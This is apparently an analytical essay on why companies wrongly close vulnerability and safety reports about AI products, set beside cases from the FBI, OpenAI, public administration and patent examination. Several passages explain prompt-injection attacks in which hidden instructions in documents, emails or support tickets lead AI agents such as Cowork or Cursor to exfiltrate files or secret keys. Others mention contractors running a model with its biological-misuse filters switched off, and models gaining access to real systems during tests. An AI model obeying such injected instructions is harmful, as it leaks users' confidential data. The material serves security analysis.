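In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an agent for general office work that can read folders on the user's computer. Two days later the AI security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrates the same kind of theft. A document with hidden instructions makes Cowork upload a confidential loan estimate to an attacker's account without asking the user for approval. The main demonstration used the model Claude Haiku, but Claude Opus 4.5, which is harder to manipulate, also leaked customer records in a separate test.

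PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw without fixing it, and said it was publishing because the company had left users to manage the risk. Anthropic had called Cowork a research preview with unique risks and advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. In *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Apostol (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer where the agent's code runs.

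The original closure cannot fully explain why the route was still open, because Anthropic reversed it after five days and Cowork came out more than ten weeks later. Accepting a report only puts it in front of people who could fix the flaw. Those people may have been slow, or they may have treated the flaw as a problem in one product and not checked the next one, but the public accounts don't show which.

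Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes the Cowork flaw as a risk the company missed. Its engineers had thought of the list of approved sites as a set of safe destinations. They now think of each entry as permission to use everything the site offers, which for Anthropic's API included storing files in anyone's account. The company fixed Cowork by adding a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that lets a request reach the API only if it carries that machine's own credentials. Rehberger had published a similar remedy in October.

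The engineers' mistake may help explain the triager's. A triager who also thought of the list as a set of safe destinations would have seen a sandbox working as designed, and would naturally have blamed the model for obeying the wrong text.

Anthropic was more receptive to reports that looked like ordinary software flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports that a project folder could make Claude Code run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by postponing the steps that ran the code until the user had agreed. No triager had to decide whether the model or the product was at fault, because the code ran regardless of what the model did.

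### Wrong channel

Anthropic's triager rejected Rehberger's report because the problem seemed to lie in the model. Other companies have apparently rejected reports for the opposite reason, that the problem lay outside the model. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), someone who reported several flaws complains that AI vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem was not theirs. The vendors accepted responsibility for the model but regarded prompt injection, website flaws, browser security and user error as out of scope. This is the summary of someone with a grievance, so it is weak evidence of how often companies give this answer. But if both answers are common, there may be no channel that accepts reports of a flaw involving both a model and the software around it.

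Sending a report to the wrong channel does little harm if staff forward it, as OpenAI's two bounty teams may do. Eight of the 264 vendors surveyed by Piao and colleagues direct AI issues to a separate form or mailbox, where reports earn no reward. Anthropic's documentation on network access suggested reporting issues with Claude's thumbs-down button, which seems a poor way to report a flaw that could expose other users' private conversations.

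### Intended behaviour

Lovable, whose AI builds apps from a user's description, had a dispute in April 2026 over what "public" meant for a project. A researcher who posts as @weezerOSINT showed that anyone with a free account could read the source code of other people's older projects. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, that code revealed database credentials. Chat histories from public projects were also visible.

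The researcher and Lovable gave different accounts of what happened to the reports. The Stack quotes the researcher as saying that the first report went in on 3 March, that Lovable marked it as triaged, and that the company then protected new projects but left existing ones open. Lovable said that its partners at HackerOne had closed reports without escalating them because they thought chats were meant to be visible. Both accounts could be true if several people reported the problem and triagers handled their reports differently.

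Lovable first denied a data breach and called the exposure "intentional behaviour". Within the day, it blamed its documentation, then HackerOne, and then issued a partial apology. According to Techzine, the company accepted that users could reasonably have expected only their published apps to be visible. Lovable restricted access to the chats after the story became public.

If HackerOne's staff did close the reports because the behavior was intended, they may have been applying Lovable's view correctly, since the company initially gave the same answer. But the complaint was that users had not understood the intended behavior. A triager who checks only whether the system works as designed will miss that problem, but could test for it by asking whether a typical user would be surprised. The flaw was in Lovable's access controls and had little to do with its AI, though users could also misunderstand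 an AI assistant that does exactly what its designers wanted.

Google gave the same reason in November 2025 for turning away a report about Antigravity, its AI coding tool. Willison (2026), a software developer whose blog collects cases of data theft through AI assistants, quotes a researcher who found that instructions hidden in code comments or documentation could make the tool leak information. According to the researcher, Google knew about the issue and marked the report as intended behaviour. However, Google's Antigravity page listed some data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that the company was working to fix.

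A company would not normally work to fix something it intended. Google's list may have covered a slightly different route, or its staff may have used "intended behaviour" to mean that they knew about the flaw and would not pay for the report. If they meant the second, a more explicit label would be much more useful to reporters.

### The user's responsibility

In August 2025 the security firm Zenity Labs reported that a malicious customer-support message could reach the coding assistant Cursor through a company's ticketing system and make it leak secret keys. Cursor replied that this was a known issue and that it always recommended reviewing each connector before installing it and using only those that read trusted content. Willison thought this advice would be hard to follow. A support inbox receives messages from strangers, so a company that connects one to its coding assistant cannot limit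 the assistant to trusted content.

Cursor's argument has some merit, because the company does not know what its customers will connect to the assistant, and makers of ordinary software are not usually responsible for everything their customers install. The argument is a reasonable ground for turning away a report when users understand the risk and can do something about it.

Evidence from Anthropic's products suggests that users often cannot spot suspicious actions. Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most may have been harmless, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. If an employee of an AI company can miss a malicious prompt,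 telling Cowork's users, many of whom are not programmers, to watch for suspicious actions is a weak safeguard.

### Already known

Ayush Paul found a way to make Claude's web-browsing tool leak a user's name, home city and employer. Willison wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic paid no bounty, saying its staff had already found the flaw. The company has since removed the feature that made the leak possible.

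Paul could not check the company's explanation because outsiders cannot see its internal list of flaws. If the explanation was true, the refusal was fair under the usual rules, under which companies pay only for new information. The refusal also left no flaw in the product, unlike the closure of Rehberger's report, though a reporter may find both equally frustrating.

Cursor and Google, by contrast, said that they knew about flaws they had not yet fixed. Staff have good reason not to investigate a known flaw twice. But a triager who closes a report as soon as it resembles a known flaw would not find out whether it describes a worse version, such as one that works more often or reaches more sensitive data.

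### Closures that were probably right

Many refused reports describe nothing that a company could usefully fix. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI will still consider a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to harm and the company could take a specific step to fix it. This seems a sensible limit for paid reports, because a user who makes a chatbot swear has mostly affected their own conversation.

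Published findings can also be weaker than they look. In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners announced four security issues in the public chatbot of Eurostar, the train operator. The developer mldangelo, who works on a tool for testing AI models, replied that most were expected behaviour or possible improvements, and that one was a minor web bug. In mldangelo's view, a finding is a vulnerability only if an attack crosses a security boundary and has a demonstrated effect, such as stolen data or an unauthorised action.

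Rehberger's report easily passes this security test, because the attack it described moved one person's data into another person's account. The test works less well for reports about model behaviour. A chatbot that gives a child advice on extreme dieting crosses no security boundary, but its developer would presumably want to know. Staff could reasonably use the test to send that report to a safety team, but it would be a mistake to use it to close the report.

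Some reports assume a breach that has not happened. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the software maintainer defnull gives examples that people wrote with AI tools about ordinary software. In one, the reporter warned that a web server could reveal a system's password file if somebody first placed a link to that file in a public folder. Anyone able to place the link would already have access they should not have. Reproducing the problem would not help the triager, because the demonstration would work every time without revealing a flaw in the server.

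### Reports that companies acted on quickly

Superhuman, which makes an AI email assistant, received a report that was very similar to Rehberger's in some ways. Hidden instructions in one email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker, again through a site that the product trusted. Willison credits the company with giving the problem high priority and issuing a fix. Superhuman treated the problem as a flaw in its product, so companies don't have to treat prompt injection as a model safety issue.

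Anthropic acted even faster on a tip from outside the company in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gives access to its models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with its filters against biological misuse switched off. This route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

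This tip was probably much easier to classify than Rehberger's report. The misuse had already happened, the people involved had no right to the access they were using, and the company could cut them off. It would have been a security matter regardless of the models' output. The 90 minutes is Anthropic's own figure and starts when the company learned of the problem, so it may leave out any time the tip sat unread.

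### Why public cases cannot give an error rate

Nearly all of these disputes are public because an unhappy reporter decided to publish. Reporters who come to agree with a closure have little reason to write about it, so the published closures are mostly ones the reporter still thinks were wrong.

Published complaints aren't enough to calculate the rate of wrongful closure, and companies generally publish neither the number of wrongful closures nor the total number of closures. Suppose a company closes 10,000 reports in a year and five reporters publish justified complaints. If those five are the only wrongful closures, the rate is 0.05%. If only one in a hundred wronged reporters publishes a complaint, there were 500 wrongful closures and the rate is 5%.

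Public cases also overrepresent security failures. Rehberger, PromptArmor and Zenity Labs specialise in security and have audiences, and security firms gain publicity from striking discoveries. They often look for data theft, which is easy to demonstrate in a video. A parent who presses a feedback button after reading a chatbot's dieting advice may never learn that anyone closed the report. The shortage of public disputes about model behaviour is therefore poor evidence that companies handle those reports well. Some security disputes are probably hidden too, because ten of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied run private bounties open only to invited researchers.

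Even a direct question from a member of Congress may not produce the missing information. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office listed questions that he thought the company had not fully answered. One was whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned it that such an incident could happen. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell whether staff received a warning that they could have dismissed.

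Companies occasionally admit mistakes that no outside reporter has complained about. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer than they should have been. The company did not say how many warnings were dismissed. The warnings came from monitoring software, so there was no reporter to object publicly.

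## When is closing a report the safest choice for the person handling it?

Some wrongful closures are mistakes, such as when a triager misreads the scope. Others may come from staff who suspect a report is real and close it anyway. In a defensive closure, a person or team closes a report because that is the safest choice for them, regardless of the evidence.

Closing an unclear report can be the safest choice even for an honest triager. Checking the report may take an afternoon, and the triager's manager can see the time spent. If the triager closes the report and the flaw was real, the harm may appear months later in another team's product, when nobody remembers the report.

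### Two thresholds

Suppose there is a probability p that a report describes a real flaw. Let C be the cost of a wasted check, and L the loss if the organisation misses a real flaw. Checking the report wastes C with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Closing the report has an expected cost of pL. The organisation should therefore check when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

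p > C / (C + L)

The triager bears only part of each cost. If a is the triager's share of C and b is the triager's share of L, the same reasoning gives the triager a different threshold:

p > aC / (aC + bL)

In an invented example, a wasted check loses the organisation 1 unit and a missed flaw loses it 200. The triager bears the whole loss from a wasted check, which uses up their own working time, so a = 1. Missed flaws rarely have consequences for the person who closed the report, so b = 0.02. The organisation's threshold for checking a report is therefore a 1/201 chance that it is real, or about 0.5%, while the triager's is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A triager who follows their own threshold will close every report with a chance between 0.5% and 20% of being real, against the organisation's interest.

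If 100 reports each have a 10% chance of being real, checking them all wastes about 90 checks and catches about ten flaws. The organisation loses 90 units on the wasted checks and saves 2,000 by catching the flaws, while the triager loses the same 90 and saves only 40.

The ratio of a to b determines whether the triager's threshold matches the organisation's. A triager who bore 2% of both costs would have the same threshold as the organisation. Defensive closure therefore comes from bearing a larger share of one cost than of the other, and an organisation can reduce it by changing either share.

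| Invented situation, with C = 1 and L = 200 | a | b | Triager's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triager bears equal shares of both costs | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| The triager pays for checks and rarely hears of missed flaws | 1 | 0.02 | 20% |
| The company sets aside time that covers half of each check | 0.5 | 0.02 | 11% |
| Nobody ever traces a missed flaw to a closure | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Checks are nearly free and a missed flaw ends the triager's career | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05% |

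In the last row the gap runs the other way, and the triager would chase reports that the organisation would rather drop.

Nobody appears to have estimated a or b for people who triage AI reports, so the model explains how the problem could arise without measuring it. The model also treats C as fixed. In a full queue, C should include whatever the triager would have found in the next report. This raises the organisation's own threshold, so closing some reports with p above 0.5% becomes sensible rationing. The model also assumes that the triager estimates p correctly. A triager who mistakes a 30% chance for a 0.3% chance has misjudged the report, but the reporter would see the same closure label either way.

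### How often officials protect themselves

The best available figures on defensive decisions come from public administration. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public body. They called a decision defensive when a person passes over the best option for the organisation and takes the one that protects them from possible consequences. They asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component.

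The managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions. About 80% reported at least one, and 17% said half or more of their decisions were defensive. Senior managers were about as likely to decide defensively as junior ones.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams responded to failure by looking for its cause rather than someone to blame, a moderate correlation of −0.31. They also reported fewer if they raised problems more freely with their own superiors, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.15. A statistical model that also included age, experience and job satisfaction explained only about 13% of the variation between managers.

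Many managers also described a defensive decision they had made or seen. In 35% of these examples, the motive was to avoid conflict with colleagues or subordinates. One manager kept a senior employee who was damaging the team, because moving that person would have meant a confrontation. Another 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors, and 13% involved a shortage of resources. Yet when the managers suggested remedies, about half wanted more resources or information. Artinger and colleagues doubted that this would remove the wish to avoid conflict. A triager who closes a report to avoid an argument with a product team would probably still close it if the queue were shorter.

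These are self-reports from managers who chose to answer, not from caseworkers. The invitation was also passed down from level to level, so a manager who expected embarrassing answers could choose not to forward it. Both this and people's reluctance to admit such decisions suggest the true figure is higher.

A survey like this cannot establish that blame causes defensive decisions, but a later experiment gives some causal evidence. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) presented scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Defensive decisions increased when psychological safety (people's confidence that their team will not punish them for admitting mistakes) was low and the leader also seemed inauthentic. An authentic leader made up for low psychological safety. The managers were responding to imagined situations, so they risked little by being brave.

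### The Parkland tip

On 14 February 2018, Nikolas Cruz, a former student, killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two warnings about him. Its deputy director, David Bowdich, gave senators a timeline of both (*Statement of David Bowdich*, 2018).

The FBI received the first warning by email on 25 September 2017, from a man in Mississippi who reported that someone using the name Nikolas Cruz had written on YouTube about becoming a professional school shooter. An agent and a local officer interviewed the man, and the agent searched FBI databases and public sources. The FBI closed the lead on 11 October because the agent believed nobody could identify the commenter. The agents could have asked YouTube for help, but according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairmen Gowdy and Goodlatte Release Key Takeaways from FBI Briefing* (2018),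 they thought the local US attorney's office was unlikely to agree.

The second warning was a phone call to the FBI's national tip line on 5 January 2018. A close friend of the Cruz family spoke to the operator for more than 13 minutes. She said Cruz had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle, wanted to kill people and was mutilating small animals. Pacific Standard's *Parkland Exposed Major Flaws in the FBI’s Tip Line* quotes her as fearing Cruz "getting into a school and just shooting the place up". She also said she had contacted the Parkland police.

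The operator searched the FBI's records and found the closed lead from Mississippi. That lead should have made the call more worrying, because the FBI had closed it for lack of an identity, which the caller was now supplying. The operator then consulted her supervisor, and the call centre closed the matter without passing it to a field office or contacting the police in Parkland.

The operator later told investigators that her supervisor had found "no lead value" in the call and had told her to close it, but the supervisor disputed this. Bowdich told senators that the nature of the conversation remained unclear because the two accounts differed (WFSU News, *After Mishandling Parkland Shooter Tip, FBI Answers Questions From Congress*, 2018). Neither employee had documented the conversation. The public evidence therefore does not show whether the supervisor stopped a worried operator or whether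 both of them considered the tip weak.

In the House briefing, Bowdich accepted that the caller had given the FBI enough to open an investigation. He also said the operator had asked none of the standard probing questions. But he told the Senate nobody will ever know whether an investigation would have prevented the shooting.

In 2017, the tip line's staff of just over 160 handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 emails, or roughly 9,000 contacts per person. Pacific Standard, drawing on reporting by the South Florida Sun Sentinel, describes a workplace that valued speed in processing calls and checking databases. KVUE, a Texas television station, reported that a supervisor generally reviewed tips with investigative merit before they went to a field office. The January tip also reached a supervisor, but staff needed only an undocumented conversation to close it.

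An operator in this position bears the burden of a longer call immediately, while most of the loss from a missed warning falls on other people. The US government later agreed to pay $127.5 million to settle 40 civil cases over the shooting, according to MPR News' *Families of Parkland shooting victims are awarded $127.5 million* (2022). Parkland fits the threshold model in these respects, but there is no public evidence that either employee was trying to protect themselves, and the record would look the same if the cause was a bad judgement made in a hurry.

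The FBI responded by doubling the number of supervising agents who review tips taken by other staff. It also planned to hire at least 62 more people and use software that flags threatening words in call transcripts, according to WLRN's *FBI Will Upgrade Tipline, Add Staff After Missing Warnings*. The Sun Sentinel later found, as Pacific Standard also recounts, that agents worried the new system encouraged them to chase "pointless tips" for fear of another Parkland. The model predicts this reaction when staff come to fear a missed tip more than a wasted check.

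### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI faced a comparable choice in June 2025, though it concerned a dangerous user rather than a flaw in an AI system. An automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that eight months later, Canadian police alleged that Van Rootselaar had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life.

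OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral. A spokesperson said the activity did not meet the company's higher threshold for one, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time.

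By the date of that letter, 26 February 2026, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible to recognize that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the same account to the police.

This suggests that the rule mattered more than any shortage of evidence. Whoever reviewed the account could have applied the old criteria correctly and still reached a decision for which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. If so, the company was responsible for the high threshold, and the decision was not a defensive closure by the reviewer.

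A high threshold is defensible here because a mistaken referral exposes private conversations and may send police to the home of someone who was writing fiction, whereas a wasted check on a software flaw takes an afternoon. If C in the earlier example were 20 instead of 1, the organisation's threshold would rise from 0.5% to about 9%.

However, the same formula can describe a gap between a company's interests and the public's. Much of the harm from a mistaken referral falls on the user, and most of the harm from a missed one falls on the victims. The company bears some of each, but not necessarily an equal share. Banning an account also deals with the company's most immediate problem, the misuse of its product, without necessarily making anyone else safer. In this case the ban did not end the misuse, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

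As with Parkland, people dispute who decided. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported on 30 complaints from people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations or politics played any part. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and set and apply the standards for referrals.

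British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without it, outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning was. If the lawsuits succeed, OpenAI will bear a larger share of the loss, which should make it more willing to refer future cases to the authorities.

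### What makes closing safer

Several features of an intake process could make a triager's threshold for closing a report differ from the organisation's. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and almost none of it comes from AI companies.

Closing a report can be safer for the person handling it when reviewers check acceptances more closely than refusals. US law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the disability insurance claims that state agencies approve before it pays them. It also checks a sample of refusals, but no rule requires it to review half of them. An examiner who approves a doubtful claim is therefore more likely to face questions about it than one who refuses, unless the applicant appeals. In the model, this means the examiner bears more of the consequences of a wrong acceptance. The rule does not prove that examiners refuse more claims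 because of it.

A reasonable argument for checking approvals more closely than refusals is that people complain when an agency wrongly refuses them, but rarely when it wrongly approves them. The economist Canice Prendergast modelled the consequences in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003). In the model, officials give in to customers too easily to avoid complaints, and an agency may sensibly respond by ignoring some legitimate complaints and biasing its oversight against customers. On this view, extra checks on approvals correct for pressure from applicants.

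The argument assumes that people whose reports are closed know enough to complain. Security researchers usually do, but people who press a feedback button may not, so lopsided review would probably do more damage in a feedback channel than in a bug bounty.

A customer will usually notice when a triager accepts a report by mistake but may never see a report that was closed by mistake. This imbalance exists both in GitLab's second check on reports that HackerOne has validated and in Intigriti's early closures. It may make triagers stricter, but that is an inference, and nobody appears to have measured it.

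A triager also has a reason to close a report when the flaw belongs to no particular team. To accept the hypothetical calendar report, for example, the triager would have to persuade one of three teams to take it. Closing the report avoids that argument, and avoiding arguments was the most common motive in the German managers' examples.

Handovers can also fail when the rules are clear. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Handling of Tips* (2024) examined how the FBI dealt with allegations of sexual offences against children. FBI policy required staff who transferred a case between field offices to speak to the receiving office and confirm that it had the case. Of the 26 transfers the auditors identified, seven had a record of a conversation, and only one complied fully with the policy. This is good evidence that cases can get lost between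 teams, but it does not establish that staff close cases to avoid a handover.

Closures that need no reasons are easier to make and harder to trace. Having to write down why a report fails adds effort to closing it, which makes closing less attractive compared with checking. A written reason also lets anyone who later finds the flaw see who dismissed the report and why, so the triager bears more of the loss if the closure was wrong. After Parkland, a preliminary FBI report recommended better documentation of conversations between call takers and supervisors. Among bounty platforms, Bugcrowd asks for a specific reason when a customer closes a report as out of scope, while HackerOne's automatic closures need none. A comparison of wrongful closures under the two kinds of rule would be valuable, but neither platform appears to have published one.

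Accepting a report in a bounty programme also usually commits the organisation to a payment, which the triager may have to defend to whoever holds the budget. This may make triagers more sceptical of expensive reports, but companies set up bounties to spend the money, so the effect could be small.

The effect of a legal duty probably depends on what triggers it. FBI employees must report suspected child abuse to local police and social services, and closing the file does not remove that duty because suspicion alone triggers it. Auditors still found no evidence of a report to local police in 47% of the incidents they reviewed. But the total number of these reports increased substantially after the FBI updated its policy in 2021, so the clearer duty did not lead staff to ignore suspected abuse. A law that applied only after a company had confirmed an incident would be riskier because staff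 could avoid the duty by leaving the report unconfirmed. This last point is an inference that has not been tested in AI intake.

### Patent examiners and the easier decision

The evidence that speed targets affect decisions is much stronger, but it comes from US patent examiners, who approve more applications when they have less time. Time pressure therefore does not always make officials more likely to refuse.

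The law presumes that a patent application is valid. To refuse one, an examiner must find a reason and explain it in writing, but approving it requires almost no justification. A common reason for refusal is that the invention was obvious. To show this, the examiner usually has to find several earlier patents or publications that each cover part of the invention, and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search, the writing and any discussion with the applicant's lawyer.

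*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, by Frakes and Wasserman, uses the fact that patent examiners get less time per application as they are promoted. Each step up the civil service pay scale cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, it falls from 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 to 23.4 at grade 14.

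They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the Patent Office finished with between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's work across grades, so the results cannot simply reflect lenient examiners winning more promotions. Supervisors also generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners should not have received better inventions.

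Approval rates increased with every promotion. A patent examiner's approval rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or about 10 points higher after allowing for years of experience. That is a large change given an average approval rate of 68%. Examiners with less time also searched less and made fewer refusals for obviousness, which take the most work.

The main difficulty with the study is that promotion changes more than examiners' time. Examiners at the top grades can sign off decisions without a colleague's review, which could also make them more lenient. But between grades 7 and 12, where review does not change, approvals had already risen by 11.5 points, or 4.9 after allowing for experience. Lighter review cannot explain that rise, though it may explain part of the later one.

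Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the extra approvals were mistakes or whether examiners with more time had been refusing too many applications. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. As American examiners were promoted to grades that gave them less time per application, the inventions they approved became less likely to be approved in Europe and Japan, which suggests that they were granting weaker patents.

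A hurried examiner could also write a vague refusal. Frakes and Wasserman thought this was unlikely to save the examiner time, because even a vague refusal takes longer to write than an approval, and the applicant can respond, which creates more work.

Accepting an AI report usually takes more work than closing it, because a closure may need only a label. Time pressure, which leads patent examiners to grant weak patents, should therefore lead intake staff to close valid reports. This is an inference from another field, but Frakes and Wasserman measured the underlying mechanism across a very large number of patent decisions.

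The patent results are evidence about effort more than about fear of blame. Fear of blame can also lead people to do either more or less. Artinger and colleagues cite research in which 93% of US doctors practised some form of defensive medicine, such as ordering scans that patients did not need. Defensive doctors do more because an unnecessary scan is easier to defend than a missed tumour, whereas a defensive triager would usually do less.

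The default is therefore whichever outcome is easier to justify. The Patent Office grants a patent when the examiner has no time to find fault with the application, while a report on HackerOne is closed as "informative" if it waits too long for an answer.

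## What do a flood of reports and automated sorting do to these decisions?

In 2026 many organisations received more reports than their triagers could examine carefully, because AI tools had made reports very easy to produce. Anyone can ask a language model to look for security flaws in a program and submit whatever it writes.

Almost all the evidence about this flood comes from ordinary software, such as operating systems and programming tools. It covers reports made with AI, such as a chatbot's write-up of a macOS flaw, rather than reports about AI, such as a parent's own account of a problem with a chatbot. Some reports are both, because people also use AI tools to test AI products, but none of the figures below counts those separately.

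The flood could still affect reports about AI, because some of them go through the same platforms. Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, said that submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false positives or low-quality AI-generated findings. Bugcrowd has not said whether the same triagers also handled reports to OpenAI. If they did, they had less time for each report.

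### How the load changed

Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, loosely estimates that valid and invalid reports have both increased tenfold. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, points out that obvious junk is quick to close, but an invalid report that looks plausible takes a skilled person an hour to rule out.

The most useful figures in Ellis's essay come from a conference talk by Joe Miller about running Microsoft's report queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to show that a reported issue did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and then fell to 24%.

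If 24% of reports have nothing to fix, Microsoft would receive 2,400 of them a month. Ruling them out would take at least 2,400 hours, or about 15 engineers working full time. At the old volume of 1,000 reports a month, a 42% share would have taken 420 hours. The time spent on these reports would therefore have grown almost sixfold even though their share fell. This comparison is rough because Ellis doesn't say how many reports were arriving when the share peaked.

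HackerOne's figure is much higher. Stephens and Timpe write in *Internal vs. Expert Triage* that 60 to 80% of the vulnerability submissions HackerOne sees are invalid, and that the platform managed more than 250,000 reports in 2025. If that share applied to the whole year, triagers dealt with at least 150,000 invalid reports. But Stephens and Timpe do not define "invalid", which might include duplicates and out-of-scope reports that describe real problems. HackerOne also sells triage, so it benefits when customers believe that most reports need filtering.

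Among the large companies, Google's open-source programme responded most drastically. It stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026, according to a notice on its rules page quoted by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The programme still accepts reports about how the software is built and shipped. Poireault notes that flaws closely linked to Google's AI products go to a separate programme, so the freeze did not close Google's channel for AI flaws.

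*Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) describes two smaller changes that Google had already tried. In March, Google's engineers complained that some reports contained invented information and that others described real coding errors with little effect on security. They began to require stronger proof of memory errors in the most important projects. A researcher had to reproduce the error with one of Google's existing automated tests or point to a fix that the project had already accepted. In April, Google stopped offering rewards or credit for product flaws in its less important projects. Google still closed the channel six months later, so neither change had reduced the load enough.

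### A flood of better reports

By contrast, reports with made-up details wore out the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, ended curl's bug bounty on 1 February 2026. His slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), show one such report, which named a function that did not exist and included the output of a debugging session that never happened.

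By October such fabrications had become uncommon at curl, and the project was receiving many good reports. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were only after money, but AI models also improved during those months, so it is unclear from the slides which change mattered more.

Triage remained hard after reports improved. Stenberg's team needs hours or even days to assess each issue, and the better reports take longer. AI tools are good at finding bugs but often wrong about whether a bug matters for security. Several people also run the same tools and send the same finding. Once the team confirms a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

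Other evidence suggests that the flood contained many real flaws. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record amount to 562 researchers. Google expected its total rewards to rise in 2026 even though it had cut some individual payments, according to *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Security Affairs). Two organisations with the same tenfold increase in reports can therefore have quite different problems, depending on how many of the new reports are valid.

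### The same screen with a longer queue

Suppose a company has an analyst or software screen reports before anyone investigates them. The screen passes 90% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones, and closes the rest. The table shows the results for three invented queues: an ordinary month, a flood of mostly invalid reports, and a flood with the same mix of valid and invalid reports as the ordinary month.

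| | Ordinary month | Mostly junk | Same mix as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Valid reports among them | 300 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Passed for investigation | 410 | 2,350 | 4,100 |
| Share of passed reports that are valid | 66% | 19% | 66% |
| Closed by the screen | 590 | 7,650 | 5,900 |
| Valid reports closed | 30 | 50 | 300 |
| Share of closed reports that are valid | 5% | 0.7% | 5% |

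During the flood of junk, a much smaller share of closed reports are valid than in an ordinary month, even though more valid reports are closed. A manager who read 100 closed reports from each period would expect to find about five mistakes in the ordinary month and fewer than one in the flood. The manager could easily conclude that the screen had improved, even though it was wrongly closing the same proportion of valid reports as before.

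A report that passes the screen in an ordinary month is probably real, but an identical report has only a 19% chance of being real during the flood of junk. The triager in the earlier threshold model checked only reports with at least a 20% chance of being real, so they would now close every report that passes the screen.

Investigation then becomes the bottleneck. If staff can investigate only 410 reports, as before, and choose them at random from the 2,350 that passed, they will reach about 79 of the 450 valid ones. They will leave the other 371 waiting or close them unread. Including the 50 valid reports that the screen closed, the company will miss 421 of 500. Staff should be able to choose better than at random, but even a good ranking will leave 1,940 reports uninvestigated.

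Ellis traces this trouble to the principle behind the queues at Bugcrowd and other companies, which was never to dismiss a real vulnerability. A skilled person therefore had to spend time on every plausible report. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, because a false alarm takes an hour, while a missed flaw stays in the product and the researcher may not bother to report again. But the principle only works if plausible but wrong reports are rare.

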